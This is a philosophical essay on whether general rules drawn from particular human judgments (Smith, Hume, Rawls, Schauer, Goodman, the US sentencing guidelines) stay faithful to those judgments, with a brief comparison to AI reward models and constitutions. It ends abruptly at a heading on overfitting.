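# Do rules drawn from human judgments stay true to those judgments when applied on their own?

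## How a general rule is formed from particular judgments

People often make general rules from judgments about particular cases. Judges decide a run of similar disputes and later state a principle that covers them. A software company asks people, many thousands of times, which of two chatbot answers they prefer, then trains a program on those choices to score new answers. People then use the rule to decide cases that nobody has judged yet, and the results may or may not match the judgments it came from. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether they do, psychologists have run experiments on it, and engineers who train AI systems now face this question in their daily work.

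### Smith's account

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people approve or condemn particular acts before they have a general rule. In time they find that they, and those around them, approve or condemn all acts of a certain kind, and they form a general rule from this pattern. Smith was disagreeing with several eminent writers who, he said, had supposed that people judge conduct as a court does, by starting with a general rule and then asking whether the act falls under it.

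Smith's example is a man who sees a murder for the first time. The killer acts from greed, envy or unjust resentment, and the victim loved and trusted him. According to Smith, the witness feels horror at once, without needing to recall that a sacred rule forbids taking innocent life and infer that this act is blameworthy because it breaks the rule. Any rule he later forms against murder will come from this horror and from what he feels at the thought of similar acts. Smith says that people who read history or romances likewise admire a generous character without first reflecting on any rule about generosity.

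The story is a thought experiment, and it supports a little less than Smith wanted. It makes it plausible that a person can reach a verdict without consulting a rule, but it can't show that no rule had already shaped the witness's feelings, since a grown man who sees his first murder has probably heard all his life that murder is wrong. Smith does allow for upbringing. Later in the chapter he describes a man in a rage who might kill an enemy over a slight, but who holds back because, "unless his education has been very singular", he has long since laid down a rule for himself against it. The account is therefore most convincing as a claim about where moral rules ultimately get their content. A child can learn from a parent to keep promises without having judged a single broken one, but on Smith's view the rule originally came from people who had judged them.

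Smith says we form moral rules from our reactions to particular acts. When someone does a thing that shocks us and we hear everybody around us express the same disgust, we are satisfied that we saw the act in the right light. We dread being the object of such feelings, so we resolve never to do anything of the sort, and we arrive at a rule that all such acts are to be avoided. Acts that everyone admires lead us in the same way to a rule to look for chances of doing likewise. Later in the book, Smith calls this process induction and says that all other general maxims are formed in the same way. He grants that induction is the work of reason, but says that reason works from first perceptions of right and wrong, which come from feeling. He counts these perceptions among the "experiments" on which people found general rules. If this is right, a clash between a moral rule and a considered verdict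 is at least some evidence against the rule, much as a failed experiment is some evidence against a theory.

AdamSmithWorks' *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith* (2021) stresses that people form moral rules by watching others, not by examining themselves, and that nothing in the process guarantees that two societies will form the same rules. The essay adds that a person's conscience may conflict with the rules of his society. A rule therefore always comes from the judgments of a particular group, and anyone who asks whether it has stayed true to "human judgment" has to specify which group's judgments they mean.

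Forming a rule from particular judgments also loses information. In Smith's example, the dying man complains mainly of his friend's betrayal, yet the rule Smith mentions forbids only the killing of an innocent person. The witness could have drawn a rule against betraying friends from the same horror. Smith writes of actions "of a certain kind, or circumstanced in a certain manner", but he does not explain how people decide which kind an action belongs to.

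### Using a rule without judging the case

A *particular judgment* is a verdict on one case, given by someone considering that case. A *rule* is anything general that turns a description of a case into a verdict or a score, such as a sentence or a trained computer model.

Smith noticed that once a rule is generally accepted, people start to cite it as a standard when they argue about complicated or doubtful acts. He thought this habit had misled the eminent writers. People in such an argument are still looking at the case and use the rule as an aid. But other passages in his book describe people who follow a rule without having the original feeling at all. A man who has received a kindness may feel no gratitude and still thank his benefactor, out of respect for the rule that one should. Similarly, we may feel nothing when we learn that a stranger in distress has just lost someone he loved,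 but still approve of his grief because experience has taught us what we would feel if we were able to enter into his situation.

Smith usually measures conduct by the reaction of an "impartial spectator", an imagined observer with no stake in the matter. General rules depend on the reactions of such spectators because they summarise them, but Bréban and Jaffro (2025), in *Rules Within or Without?*, call this dependence "genetic, not epistemic". The spectators' reactions explain where the rule came from, but a person who follows the rule does not ask what a spectator would feel about the case in front of him. As Bréban and Jaffro read Smith, the whole function of the rule is to make that question unnecessary.

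A rule is *applied alone* when people use it to settle a case without anyone judging that case afresh. Smith had a reason to welcome this, since he thought that people deceive themselves about their own conduct when they feel a strong passion. But the feelings from which people drew the rule play no part in the new decision, so nobody is in a position to notice if the new case differs from the old ones in a way that would have changed those feelings.

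The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes Smith as leaning strongly toward particularism, roughly the view that moral judgment rests on the details of each case and not on general principles. On this reading, rules have a limited role. They bar the worst conduct, such as murder and theft, and let people of ordinary virtue behave decently. Within those limits, a fully virtuous person acts without rules, somewhat as an artist shapes clay.

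### Four verdicts on broken promises

To see what staying true to a set of judgments could mean, suppose some friends consider four broken promises, one at a time, and agree about each.

- Someone has promised to have lunch with a colleague, and skips it because a better invitation arrives. The friends call this wrong.
- Someone has borrowed a sum of money and promised to return it, and keeps it. They call this wrong too.
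- Someone misses the promised lunch in order to take an injured stranger to hospital. They say that this is allowed.
- Someone has made a promise only because of threats, and breaks it. This, they say, is allowed as well.

The verdicts are all ordinary. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, W. D. Ross gives nearly the same answer about the hospital: he would think himself justified in breaking a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident or help the victims of one. He brings up the case because his opponents use it to support a general rule about doing the most good. They hold that he judges as he does because he expects breaking the promise to bring about more good. Ross resists that rule, though he accepts the verdict.

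The friends now look for a rule of their own. "Breaking a promise is wrong" takes care of the better invitation and the unpaid debt, but it condemns the trip to hospital and the promise made under threat. So they add two exceptions:

> Breaking a promise is wrong unless keeping it would cause serious harm or it was coerced.

This is a small example of Smith's induction. The friends have decided that harm and coercion matter and have dropped every other detail, such as whether a promise was about lunch or money, how well the people knew each other, and what the better invitation was. Their rule also depends heavily on the word "cause". Keeping the lunch appointment would not injure the stranger, who is already injured, so the rule covers the hospital case only if "causing" harm includes leaving somebody without help. The friends know they mean this because they remember the case, but someone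 who has only the wording of the rule might read it differently.

### Fit, prediction and correction

*Fit* is how closely a rule reproduces the judgments people drew it from. The friends' rule gives the right answer in all four cases, or in three if the reader takes "cause" narrowly, while the simpler rule "breaking a promise is wrong" gives it in two. Fit is easy to check because the verdicts are already known, but it is also easy to achieve. A list of the four cases and their verdicts would fit perfectly and would give no answer about a fifth case.

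*Prediction* is how well a rule matches the verdicts the same judges would give on new cases. Suppose a man asks a neighbour for money to pay for his daughter's operation. The neighbour promises it, then finds out that there is no daughter. The sum is modest enough that paying it would do no serious harm, and the man made no threats. Neither exception applies, so under the rule it is wrong to break the promise. But the friends would very probably say that the neighbour owes the man nothing, in which case the rule fails at prediction despite its perfect fit.

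This failure is discovered only if someone asks the friends. A rule's bad fit with past verdicts can be found by checking the records, but a bad prediction goes unnoticed while the rule is applied alone, because there is no new verdict to compare it with. Even when the friends are available, it is not entirely clear what to ask them, since their answers may depend on how much they know about the case and on whether they are tired or have an interest in the outcome.

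A rule can also predict new judgments well while fitting the collected ones badly. Suppose the colleague who sat waiting in the restaurant is one of the friends and, still annoyed, says that missing the lunch was wrong, hospital or no hospital. If her judgment is added to the collection, the friends' rule no longer reproduces every judgment in it. But when the next accident disrupts someone else's lunch, she will most likely agree with the others. Rewriting the rule to match what she said in annoyance would improve its fit but make its predictions worse. When some of the old judgments were poor, a good rule should not fit all of them.

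*Correction* is a different test because it concerns what people do with the rule as well as what the rule contains. A rule passes if people revise it when a sound judgment goes against it. Suppose two lending clubs adopt the friends' sentence word for word. In the first, the members hear about the invented daughter, agree that the neighbour owes nothing, and add a third exception for promises obtained by deceit. In the second, the treasurer finds neither harm nor coercion and tells the neighbour to pay. When the members protest, he answers that the rule is the rule. The sentence had the same fit and predictive power in both clubs when they adopted it, but only the first club keeps it open to correction.

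A correctable rule can still fail the other tests. A club could start from "breaking a promise is always wrong" and amend it after every bad result, but its members would have to live through a string of bad rulings before the rule became useful. Another club might have an excellent rule and no procedure for changing it, and the lack of one would not matter until the rule got a case wrong.

The definition includes the word "sound" because a rule that had to give way to every judgment against it would give way to the person with the better invitation, who at that moment sees nothing wrong in skipping lunch. He thinks he has found an exception, and so do the members who hear about the invented daughter. To treat the two cases differently, people need a way to tell a real exception from an excuse, and counting past verdicts will not provide one.

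### Rules that machines make from judgments

Developers of AI systems produce rules of this kind on a large scale. One common form is the *reward model*. People compare two outputs that an AI system has produced for the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a model on many of these comparisons so that it tends to score the chosen output higher, then use its scores to train another AI model. Each comparison is a particular judgment, and the reward model is the rule, although it is not written in words. It is applied on its own whenever it scores an output that no person has looked at. If the requests included questions about broken promises, the scores might come to favour answers that excuse the trip to hospital, even though nobody wrote that exception down.

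In AI development, a *constitution* is a written list of principles for judging or training an AI model. People can write the list themselves or derive it from human choices, for instance by having a language model propose principles that would explain why people preferred one output to another. A model then uses the principles to judge new outputs. People can inspect and argue about the list, as the friends can with their sentence about promises. But they also face the friends' difficulty over "cause", because the model interpreting the words did not make the judgments behind them.

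## When a summary of past judgments becomes a binding standard

The friends' sentence about promises began as a summary of their verdicts, so a new, conflicting verdict would have shown that the sentence was incomplete. The treasurer of the second lending club used the same sentence as a standard and counted any verdict that conflicted with it as a mistake.

People can give a rule this status on purpose, as a legislature does when it passes a law. They can also drift into it.

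### Maxims that outlast their reasons

In *Of the measures of allegiance*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that people are "mightily addicted to general rules" and often apply their maxims where the original reasons for them no longer hold. When two cases are alike in many respects, people tend to treat them alike even if they differ in the respect that matters most.

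Hume was thinking of obedience to government. He held that people submit to a government because it gives them a security they could never have on their own. If a ruler becomes an intolerable tyrant, their interest in obeying disappears, and so does the obligation that rests directly on it. But people also feel a moral duty to obey, and this feeling might outlive the interest. Subjects who have long judged obedience to be right might think themselves bound in conscience to obey a tyrant, against their own good and everyone else's.

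Hume agrees that general rules commonly extend beyond the principles behind them, and that we seldom make an exception unless it has the qualities of a general rule and rests on "very numerous and common instances". But he argues that tyranny meets this condition. Rulers have the same nature as everyone else, and although their position gives them a more immediate interest in keeping order, their passions often lead them into cruelty and ambition. People have learned to expect this from history and ordinary experience, so they have formed a further rule that allows resistance in flagrant cases. As evidence, he notes that readers of history side with the people who took up arms against Dionysius, Nero and Philip II.

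Hume's argument that subjects may resist a tyrant has the awkward consequence that an exception to a rule holds only if the reason for the rule lapses often enough for people to notice a pattern. An exception for promises obtained by deceit would probably qualify, since people lie to get money every day, but one that came up once in a century would not, even if the reason for the rule were just as absent. Rare cases therefore mostly can't correct a habitual rule. Hume could accept this because he held that the general opinion of mankind is "perfectly infallible" in morals. Someone who doubts that can agree with his psychology and still think that the rare exception is a real one.

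In *Hume's "General Rules"*, Chamberlain argues that what Hume usually called general rules are "not really rules at all". He reads them as beliefs about cause and effect that come to mind by association, too fast for reflection to prevent them. One example in the *Treatise* is a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage. He knows that the bars will hold him, but whenever he looks down he vividly imagines falling, because in his experience great heights and falls have gone together. Similarly, someone who has absorbed the prejudice that Irishmen have no wit will keep expecting dull remarks from an Irishman who is plainly amusing. According to Chamberlain, reflection cannot remove these beliefs but can outweigh them, as the man in the cage can do by attending to the bars and remembering other things that iron has held up.

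Some scholars whom Chamberlain cites think instead that a general rule in Hume's sense has the content of a statistical or universal generalisation, which is much closer to what most people would call a rule. The passage on allegiance partly supports both readings. The tendency to lump together cases that merely look alike sounds quick and automatic. But Hume also writes there of maxims that we "establish", and of forming a rule to regulate our conduct, and these sound like things people can state and think about. If Chamberlain is even partly right, people can feel bound by a summary before anyone has decided that it should bind them. A person might remember why a rule exists, see that the reason doesn't apply today, and still feel that breaking the rule would be wrong.

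### Records and commands

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that a general statement drawn from experience is a kind of record. When we conclude that the Duke of Wellington, who was alive when Mill wrote, will one day die, our evidence is the deaths of all the people who lived before him, not the statement that all men are mortal. That statement is a note we made of what those deaths entitled us to infer, and when we apply it we are reading that note.

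Mill considered these notes immensely useful, since nobody could keep all the cases in mind. He also thought that writing such a note exposes weak evidence. A Roman who had lived under a run of good emperors might have assumed that the next one, Commodus, would rule justly. If he had stated his reasoning as "all Roman emperors are just", he would have thought at once of Nero, who was unjust.

A general rule laid down by a legislator is a command, and the judge who applies it has no earlier observations to go back to. He starts from the rule and has to work out whether the legislator meant it to cover the case in front of him. In Mill's view, a person who applies a record is also interpreting, but he can check the observations behind it. A command can be foolish or cruel, but it can't be inaccurate in the way a record can, because it doesn't report anything. When the treasurer refused to hear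 the members, he was treating a record as a command.

Mill saw that people can turn a summary of past judgments into a binding standard merely by forgetting the cases behind it. A conclusion once drawn from too little evidence then becomes a maxim. People might reject the same evidence if they met it today, but having forgotten the particulars, they don't think to reopen the question. The eminent writers whom Smith criticised made a similar error when they treated settled rules as the foundation of moral judgment.

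### Rules that report and rules that create

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of the difference between a report and a standard in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). He was defending utilitarianism, which judges acts or institutions by how much good they do overall. Critics had objected that a utilitarian would have to break a promise, or hang an innocent man, whenever this did slightly more good than the alternative. Rawls replied that they had confused two ways of thinking about rules.

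On what Rawls calls the summary view, people first decide particular cases by applying a more basic standard, such as the utilitarian principle. When similar cases recur and the decisions agree, someone writes down the result as a rule to save time. Rawls's example is a person who has to decide whether to tell a fatally ill man what his illness is. He decides against it, perhaps on several occasions, and forms a rule of not telling. The cases come before the rule, since a man can be fatally ill and ask about his illness whether or not anyone has a policy on it. How general the rule is depends on the percentage of cases in which it gives the same decision as judging each case correctly on its own. Anyone may set the rule aside, because the earlier decisions may have been mistaken or because the present case is unusual.

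The rules of a practice, by contrast, create the actions they govern. A person can throw a ball or swing a piece of wood anywhere, but can strike out only in a game of baseball. Rawls imagines a batter who asks for four strikes instead of three because he believes this would be best on this occasion. Rawls says the kindest response would be to take the request as a joke. The batter can argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but then he is speaking as a reformer, not as a batter. He also can't make his turn at bat a one-off exception, because any exceptions a practice has are part of its rules.

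Rawls treats promising as a practice. The rule that people should keep promises could not have started as a finding that keeping them had usually turned out well, because there would have been no promises to observe unless people already understood that people keep promises. The point of promising is to give up the freedom to do whatever later seems best, so that other people can plan. Rawls writes that for someone who has promised, "weighing the case on its merits is not open to him". This applies even to a son who made his dying father a promise about the estate with nobody else in the room. The son may still plead an excuse that the practice recognises, and extremely severe consequences may be one. He may not plead only that breaking the promise was best on the whole, and if he did, we would wonder whether he knew what a promise was.

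On this account, the friends were working out which excuses their practice allows, not whether people should keep promises. Rawls grants that people with different upbringings may disagree about which excuses count, because nobody has codified the practice. The neighbour's position also looks different. If deceit is a recognised excuse that the friends forgot to write down, their sentence described the practice incompletely, and the treasurer was wrong by the practice's own standards.

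Rawls did not think his two conceptions covered every rule, and he expected borderline cases. In his final footnote, he says that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life, so the practice view suits law better than most moral argument. Smith's rule against murder, for example, is not a practice rule, because one person can kill another even if no rule exists.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rawls, "Two Concepts of Rules"*, a handout from an ethics course, raises a problem for both rules of thumb and practices. If people may question a rule of thumb every time, they may have to examine each case to find out whether the rule holds in it, and then the rule saves them no effort. As for practices, a batter can't sensibly ask for a fourth strike, but the person pitching to a child can ask whether to throw the ball again. Similarly, a judge who accepts the practice of punishment and knows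 that a man robbed a bank can still ask whether to have him locked up, because people can be locked up without a legal system even if punishment can't exist without one.

This last objection seems right. A person can always describe what he is about to do without mentioning the practice, and then ask whether he should do it. Rawls's logical point explains why a batter cannot have a fourth strike, but not why a judge should put aside his own view of the case. The judge should do that only if the rule has some authority over him.

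### Entrenched generalisations

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), explains binding rules without appealing to practices. For him, a rule is a generalisation with a justification behind it. For instance, the law might set the driving age at sixteen because only responsible people should drive. This generalisation is over-inclusive because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it allows some reckless adults to drive. Even a generalisation that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may turn out not to fit a case that nobody had imagined.

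When a rule fits a case poorly, an official who treats it as a rule of thumb follows its purpose instead and lets the careful fifteen-year-old drive. An official who treats the rule as entrenched takes his being under sixteen as a reason in itself to refuse him, however well he drives. In Schauer's words, a rule is "not some entity, but rather a relationship or status". The same sentence can therefore be a rule of thumb for one official and a binding rule for another, as it was in the two lending clubs.

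Schauer also gives the example of a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". The rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog, even though keeping it out does nothing for the rule's purpose, and it does not exclude a bear or a pig. Schauer says that an official who admits the guide dog seems to assert less authority than one who stretches the rule to cover the bear, but that this impression depends on whether one worries more about officials doing too much or too little.

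Rules can bind people to different degrees. Schauer describes a position between strict obedience and treating a rule as a rule of thumb, in which officials weigh all the features of each case, including the value of having a rule. He thinks that judges in much of American law instead follow the applicable rule unless a quick look turns up a very strong reason not to. This would explain why some judges apply a rule while openly regretting the result. If they were free to choose between the rule and their own view of the case, we would expect them to choose their own view more often. Schauer offers this account tentatively, based on a reading of selected cases rather than a count.

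He also suggests measuring how much a rule constrains someone by the proportion of its results that differ from those she would have reached without it. "Do not eat bats" is a precise rule, but it constrains hardly anyone. A rule that predicted her judgments perfectly would therefore never constrain her. Entrenchment makes a difference only where the rule fails to predict someone's judgment, so the cases that test whether a rule is binding are those in which it departs from somebody's judgment.

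### No vehicles in the park

Two legal philosophers gave this subject its standard example in 1958. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, which someone has to decide on grounds beyond the words themselves.

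Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* with a case that seems to lie in the core of the rule. Local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a memorial seems to have little to do with the reasons for banning vehicles. Fuller used the case to argue that people cannot apply a rule without thinking about what it is for.

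Suppose the park keepers reached their rule by judging cases. They turned away a delivery van that nearly hit a child, a motorcycle because of its noise, and a car that had churned up the grass, and then they put up a sign. If the sign only summarizes those judgments, a keeper can let the memorial in, because a truck on a pedestal won't hit anyone, make noise or damage the grass. The sign is not a practice rule, because people can drive into a park whether or not there is a ban. But the keepers may well expect one another to obey it. Their rule would then come from earlier cases, like a summary, but still bind them, like the rules of a practice.

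Schauer's account allows for this. If the keepers have entrenched the ban, each of them has a reason to keep the truck out simply because it is a vehicle, even though the ban is over-inclusive here. The ban is also under-inclusive, because it doesn't cover a brass band or a horse that tramples the flower beds. A keeper can't learn from the wording on the sign whether he may make an exception. That depends on what the other keepers, or the town council, have authorised him to do.

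Fuller would object to this description. If the ban's purpose helps determine what it covers, perhaps it never covered the memorial, and no exception is needed. But most people can see that a working truck is a vehicle before they think about why the ban exists. This supports Schauer, who separates what a rule's words indicate from how much authority they have. Fuller's argument is stronger for toy cars and roller skates, where the meaning of "vehicle" gives little help, although Hart had already conceded that the word alone would not settle those cases.

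### Why bind people to a rule that is sometimes wrong

The most familiar argument for binding rules is that they make decisions predictable, so that people can plan. Schauer accepts that this is sometimes a good reason, but he says it is often overstated and bases his own case on other reasons.

The main one is that the people who apply rules make mistakes. His example is a police officer who by law may not carry out electronic surveillance without a court order, except in certain emergencies. She might correctly see that secret surveillance in some other case would stop a dangerous criminal and do no harm. But if officers could act on conclusions like this, they would also act on mistaken ones. Schauer compares a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand cases with one that produces ten. The better procedure may still require officials to reach some results that are plainly wrong.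 The argument is stronger when the person deciding has an interest in the outcome, because of the self-deception that Smith described.

Another reason to treat a rule as binding is the division of authority. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might be right that thirty-five would now be a better guarantee of maturity, but most people would still say it had no right to change the number by itself. Rawls raises a related worry, that a power that seems useful in one carefully described case can look much worse as part of an institution. He imagines an institution called "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they think this best for society. He asks who would check these officials and how the public would know whether a convicted man was guilty.

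Schauer does not claim that rules are always good. In his view, whether officials should have the power to revise a rule depends on who they are and where they work, and he doubts that judges are special enough for anyone to assume they will use that power well.

J. J. C. Smart gave the classic objection in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He argued that it is superstitious "rule-worship" to keep a rule when you know that breaking it in a particular case would produce more of the good it was adopted to produce. He was attacking a form of utilitarianism, but the charge also seems to fit the treasurer, who makes the neighbour give a liar money in order to follow a rule that was meant to record what the friends thought fair.

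Schauer responds by separating the person who follows a rule from the person who imposes it. He assumes for the sake of argument that it is irrational, and perhaps immoral, for anyone to do something other than what she thinks best, all things considered. It may still be rational and moral for the designer of an institution to stop her from acting on her judgment if people in her position are likely to get too many cases wrong. The designer could punish every breach, much as American courts exclude illegally obtained evidence even when it was best to seize it. Or the designer could punish only the breaches that turn out to be mistakes, but so severely that people break the rule only when they are nearly certain they are right. Schauer thinks the second approach would be easier to carry out, because people are reluctant to punish someone whose disobedience turned out for the best.

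This answer defends the designer well but the treasurer less well. The designer is considering all the cases together, while the treasurer has one case in front of him and a room full of members who agree that the rule gives the wrong result in it. Distrust of the decider is a strong reason to follow the rule when a single member, who may want to escape a promise of his own, claims to have found an exception. It is a much weaker reason when the people who object are the source of the rule and have no stake in the case.

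### The US Federal Sentencing Guidelines

American federal courts have applied sentencing guidelines both as binding law and as advice. Until the 1980s, federal judges chose sentences within very wide limits, and similar offenders could receive very different punishments. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines. The Act required the Commission to start by finding out the average sentences judges had been imposing and how long prisoners had actually served, but did not bind it to those averages.

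According to the introduction to the Commission's *Guidelines Manual*, the commissioners started from past practice because people disagreed about whether sentences should mainly reflect what offenders deserve or mainly prevent crime. Data about existing sentences let them proceed without resolving this. They analysed 10,000 presentence investigations (reports on defendants that probation officers prepare for the judge) and other records to see which features of a crime had affected sentences. The resulting table has 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history, and each cell gives a range of months in prison.

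This was Smith's induction carried out with statistics, except that the Commission deliberately departed from the data in several places. Judges had punished economic crimes such as fraud and tax evasion more lightly than apparently comparable offences, often with probation alone, and the Commission decided that this was too lenient. It departed from past drug sentences for a different reason, which was to build its ranges around the mandatory minimums that Congress had enacted in 1986. Those minimums were based on the weight of the drug and treated one gram of crack cocaine like a hundred grams of powder.

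The guidelines took effect in 1987, and the statute made them binding. A judge had to choose a sentence within the range unless she found a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. The *Manual* described each guideline as covering a "heartland" of typical cases and allowed judges to "depart" from the range in an atypical one. In effect, this was an entrenched rule with a narrow exception. A judge who thought the range too harsh for a typical offence still had to choose a sentence within it.

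The federal sentencing guidelines were binding until *United States v. Booker* (2005). On the facts the jury had found, they allowed Freddie Booker a sentence of at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found, without the jury, that Booker had possessed much more crack and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that binding guidelines of this kind violated the right to a jury trial, and it struck out the provision that made them mandatory. The numbers in the sentencing table stayed the same but became advisory. Judges still have to calculate the range and consider it, so it has more standing than one of Rawls's summaries, which anyone may discard. But they may impose a different sentence if the purposes listed in the statute call for one.

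While the ranges were binding, a sentence inside the range was poor evidence that the judge agreed with it. Once they became advisory, the Commission could learn more from a sentence about the judge's own view of the case, although the range may still have influenced her choice.

In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a sentence below the crack guideline. Derrick Kimbrough's range was 19 to 22.5 years, and the judge gave him 15, partly because he thought the hundred-to-one ratio treated crack too harshly. The Court noted that the Commission usually based its ranges on sentencing data and national experience but had not done so for crack, so the crack ranges were not a good example of its characteristic work. The Court left open whether appeal courts should look more closely when a judge rejects other guidelines in an ordinary case. But it treated a guideline's origin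 as relevant to how much respect judges owe it, and a range not based on past judgments had a weaker claim to that respect.

Amendments that took effect on 1 November 2025 removed most of the *Manual*'s provisions on departures. After *Booker*, judges had worked in three steps: they calculated the range, considered whether the *Manual* allowed a departure, and then weighed the broader factors in the statute. The Commission deleted the second step because judges had come to rely less on departures and more on the statutory factors. It said that it did not intend to change outcomes, since a fact that once supported a departure can still support a sentence outside the range. But many exceptions that were formally part of the rules, as exceptions are in one of Rawls's practices, now depend mostly on how a judge weighs the individual case.

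## Why many different rules fit the same judgments

The US Sentencing Commission built one sentencing table out of its records of past cases. It could have built others that matched the same records but gave different ranges for offences that had not yet come before a court. Anyone who draws a rule from judgments faces this choice, for a reason that takes a few steps to state:

1. People have judged only a finite number of cases.
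2. Many different rules reproduce any finite set of verdicts.
3. Some of those rules give opposite verdicts on a case that nobody has judged.
4. When two rules give opposite verdicts, at most one of them matches what the judges would say.

A rule can therefore fit every verdict in the collection and still get the next one wrong. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, because the evidence does not determine which rule to choose. The steps are hard to fault. Step 2 holds because reversing a fitting rule's answer on one unjudged case produces a different rule that still fits every verdict. A stronger objection is that such altered rules are silly, and that sensible people who look at the same verdicts will settle on the same rule.

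### A second rule about promises

The friends' sentence was "Breaking a promise is wrong unless keeping it would cause serious harm or it was coerced." Suppose one of them finds the two exceptions untidy and proposes a different rule:

> Breaking a promise is wrong when breaking it does more harm than good.

This balancing rule gives the same four verdicts, but only under certain assumptions about the harms. The colleague's wasted hour and hurt feelings have to outweigh whatever the better invitation adds to the other person's day. The lender has to lose more than the borrower gains by keeping the money. The injured stranger's need has to outweigh the colleague's wait, and the person who promised under threat has to gain more by breaking the promise than the person who threatened him loses. These assumptions are ordinary, but they come from the cases, not the rule. If the lender were so rich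 that he never missed the money, and the borrower spent it on a wonderful holiday, the balancing rule would let the borrower keep it, but the friends' sentence would not.

The two rules also disagree about a secret deathbed promise. A woman is alone with a dying friend, who asks her to keep his collection of railway timetables together, and she promises. A dealer later offers her a good price for the best items, and she could spend the money on books for the local school. Nobody threatened her to get the promise, and the school will manage without the books, so selling is wrong under the friends' sentence. Under the balancing rule she may sell, because the children gain, nobody is disappointed, and trust in promises doesn't suffer when nobody will ever hear of this one.

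A defender of the balancing rule could say that ignoring a dead man's wishes harms him. If that harm is large enough, the rules give the same verdict again, but we can't tell from the four verdicts whether the dead can be harmed. The balancing rule is also worth taking seriously, since Ross and his opponents held rival views of this kind while agreeing about the trip to hospital.

### Green and grue

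Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983) contains the best-known general form of the problem. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined has been green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first rule implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that we could define infinitely many words like this, all leading to incompatible predictions.

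"Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman also said. He gave the example that every word his audience had heard from him so far came before the last sentence of the lecture. He hoped this did not lead them to expect the same of every word still to come.

A grue-like rule about promises would follow the friends' sentence in every case that someone has judged before today and give the opposite verdict in all other cases, so it would fit every judgment made so far. Like the definition of "grue", this rule mentions a date. Goodman answers the objection that a proper rule should not do so by arguing that whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on the language one starts from. He imagines people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if it is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green.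 These people would have to mention *t* to define our word "green".

Goodman's own solution is to prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in far more past predictions. He calls this record of use entrenchment, a term Schauer uses differently, in connection with a rule's authority. The article *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate too. Even if it works, it removes only the strange rivals. People have talked about harm, good and coercion for as long as they have talked about promises, so neither of the two promise rules uses obviously more entrenched words.

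Goodman calls two conflicting hypotheses "nonprojectible" when both have support, neither has a known counterexample, and neither uses better entrenched words than the other. The evidence then does not entitle anyone to extend either hypothesis to new cases. By this standard, the friends' four verdicts do not justify applying either rule to the deathbed promise.

### Everyday cases and extreme ones

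Two people could hold these rival rules for years without noticing the difference. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, explains why, starting with an example about physical strength. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so for most purposes we can just call someone strong. But the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. On a graph, the two measures form a long, narrow cloud of points. Everyone near the upper tip scores high on both, so small differences decide who comes first on each.

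Alexander thinks that people learn the word "happy" in a similar way. A child hears that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain is not. She can't tell from these examples whether happiness means satisfaction with life or pleasant feelings, since the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. Later she meets a Finn who is very satisfied but feels little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican for whom the reverse is true. She will have an opinion about which of them is happier, but another child who learned from the same examples may disagree. Surveys show a similar split, with Scandinavians ranking happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin Americans when the question is about positive emotion, and Africans when it is about how meaningful life is.

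A reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated across the whole range, because a very meaningful life is one of constant struggle. If so, people who equate happiness with meaning and people who equate it with pleasant feelings should disagree about how happy ordinary lives are, as well as unusual ones. That would damage the happiness example, but the argument about morality doesn't depend on it.

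According to Alexander, every moral system has had to match the same everyday verdicts, such as that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put rules first all reach these verdicts, but for different reasons. The utilitarian's reasons, followed far enough, lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and the believer's lead to everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander admits that the comparison with muscles fails here, because the person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, while the believer finds the utilitarian's ideal universe abominable. He instead compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, several of which share the same track for many stops and then end up far apart.

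The train map is the better picture because it explains both the agreement and the split. People would have dropped a moral theory that implied we should rob the poor, so the surviving theories agree on such cases, but nothing comparable has made them agree about rats on heroin. The deathbed promise shows that a much less extreme case can divide them if it separates features that normally go together. A broken promise usually lets down someone who was relying on it, so everyday cases can't show whether the friends object to the broken promise or to the disappointment.

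Alexander adds that his own moral sense seems to follow several rules at once, and that once those rules diverge, every outcome they lead to seems awful to him. People like him may have no settled judgment about some extreme cases, which would leave a rule nothing to predict there.

### Exceptions for every odd verdict

People can always add exceptions to a rule until it fits every verdict. They then risk what statisticians call *overfitting*, where the rule matches accidents in the data that will not recur.

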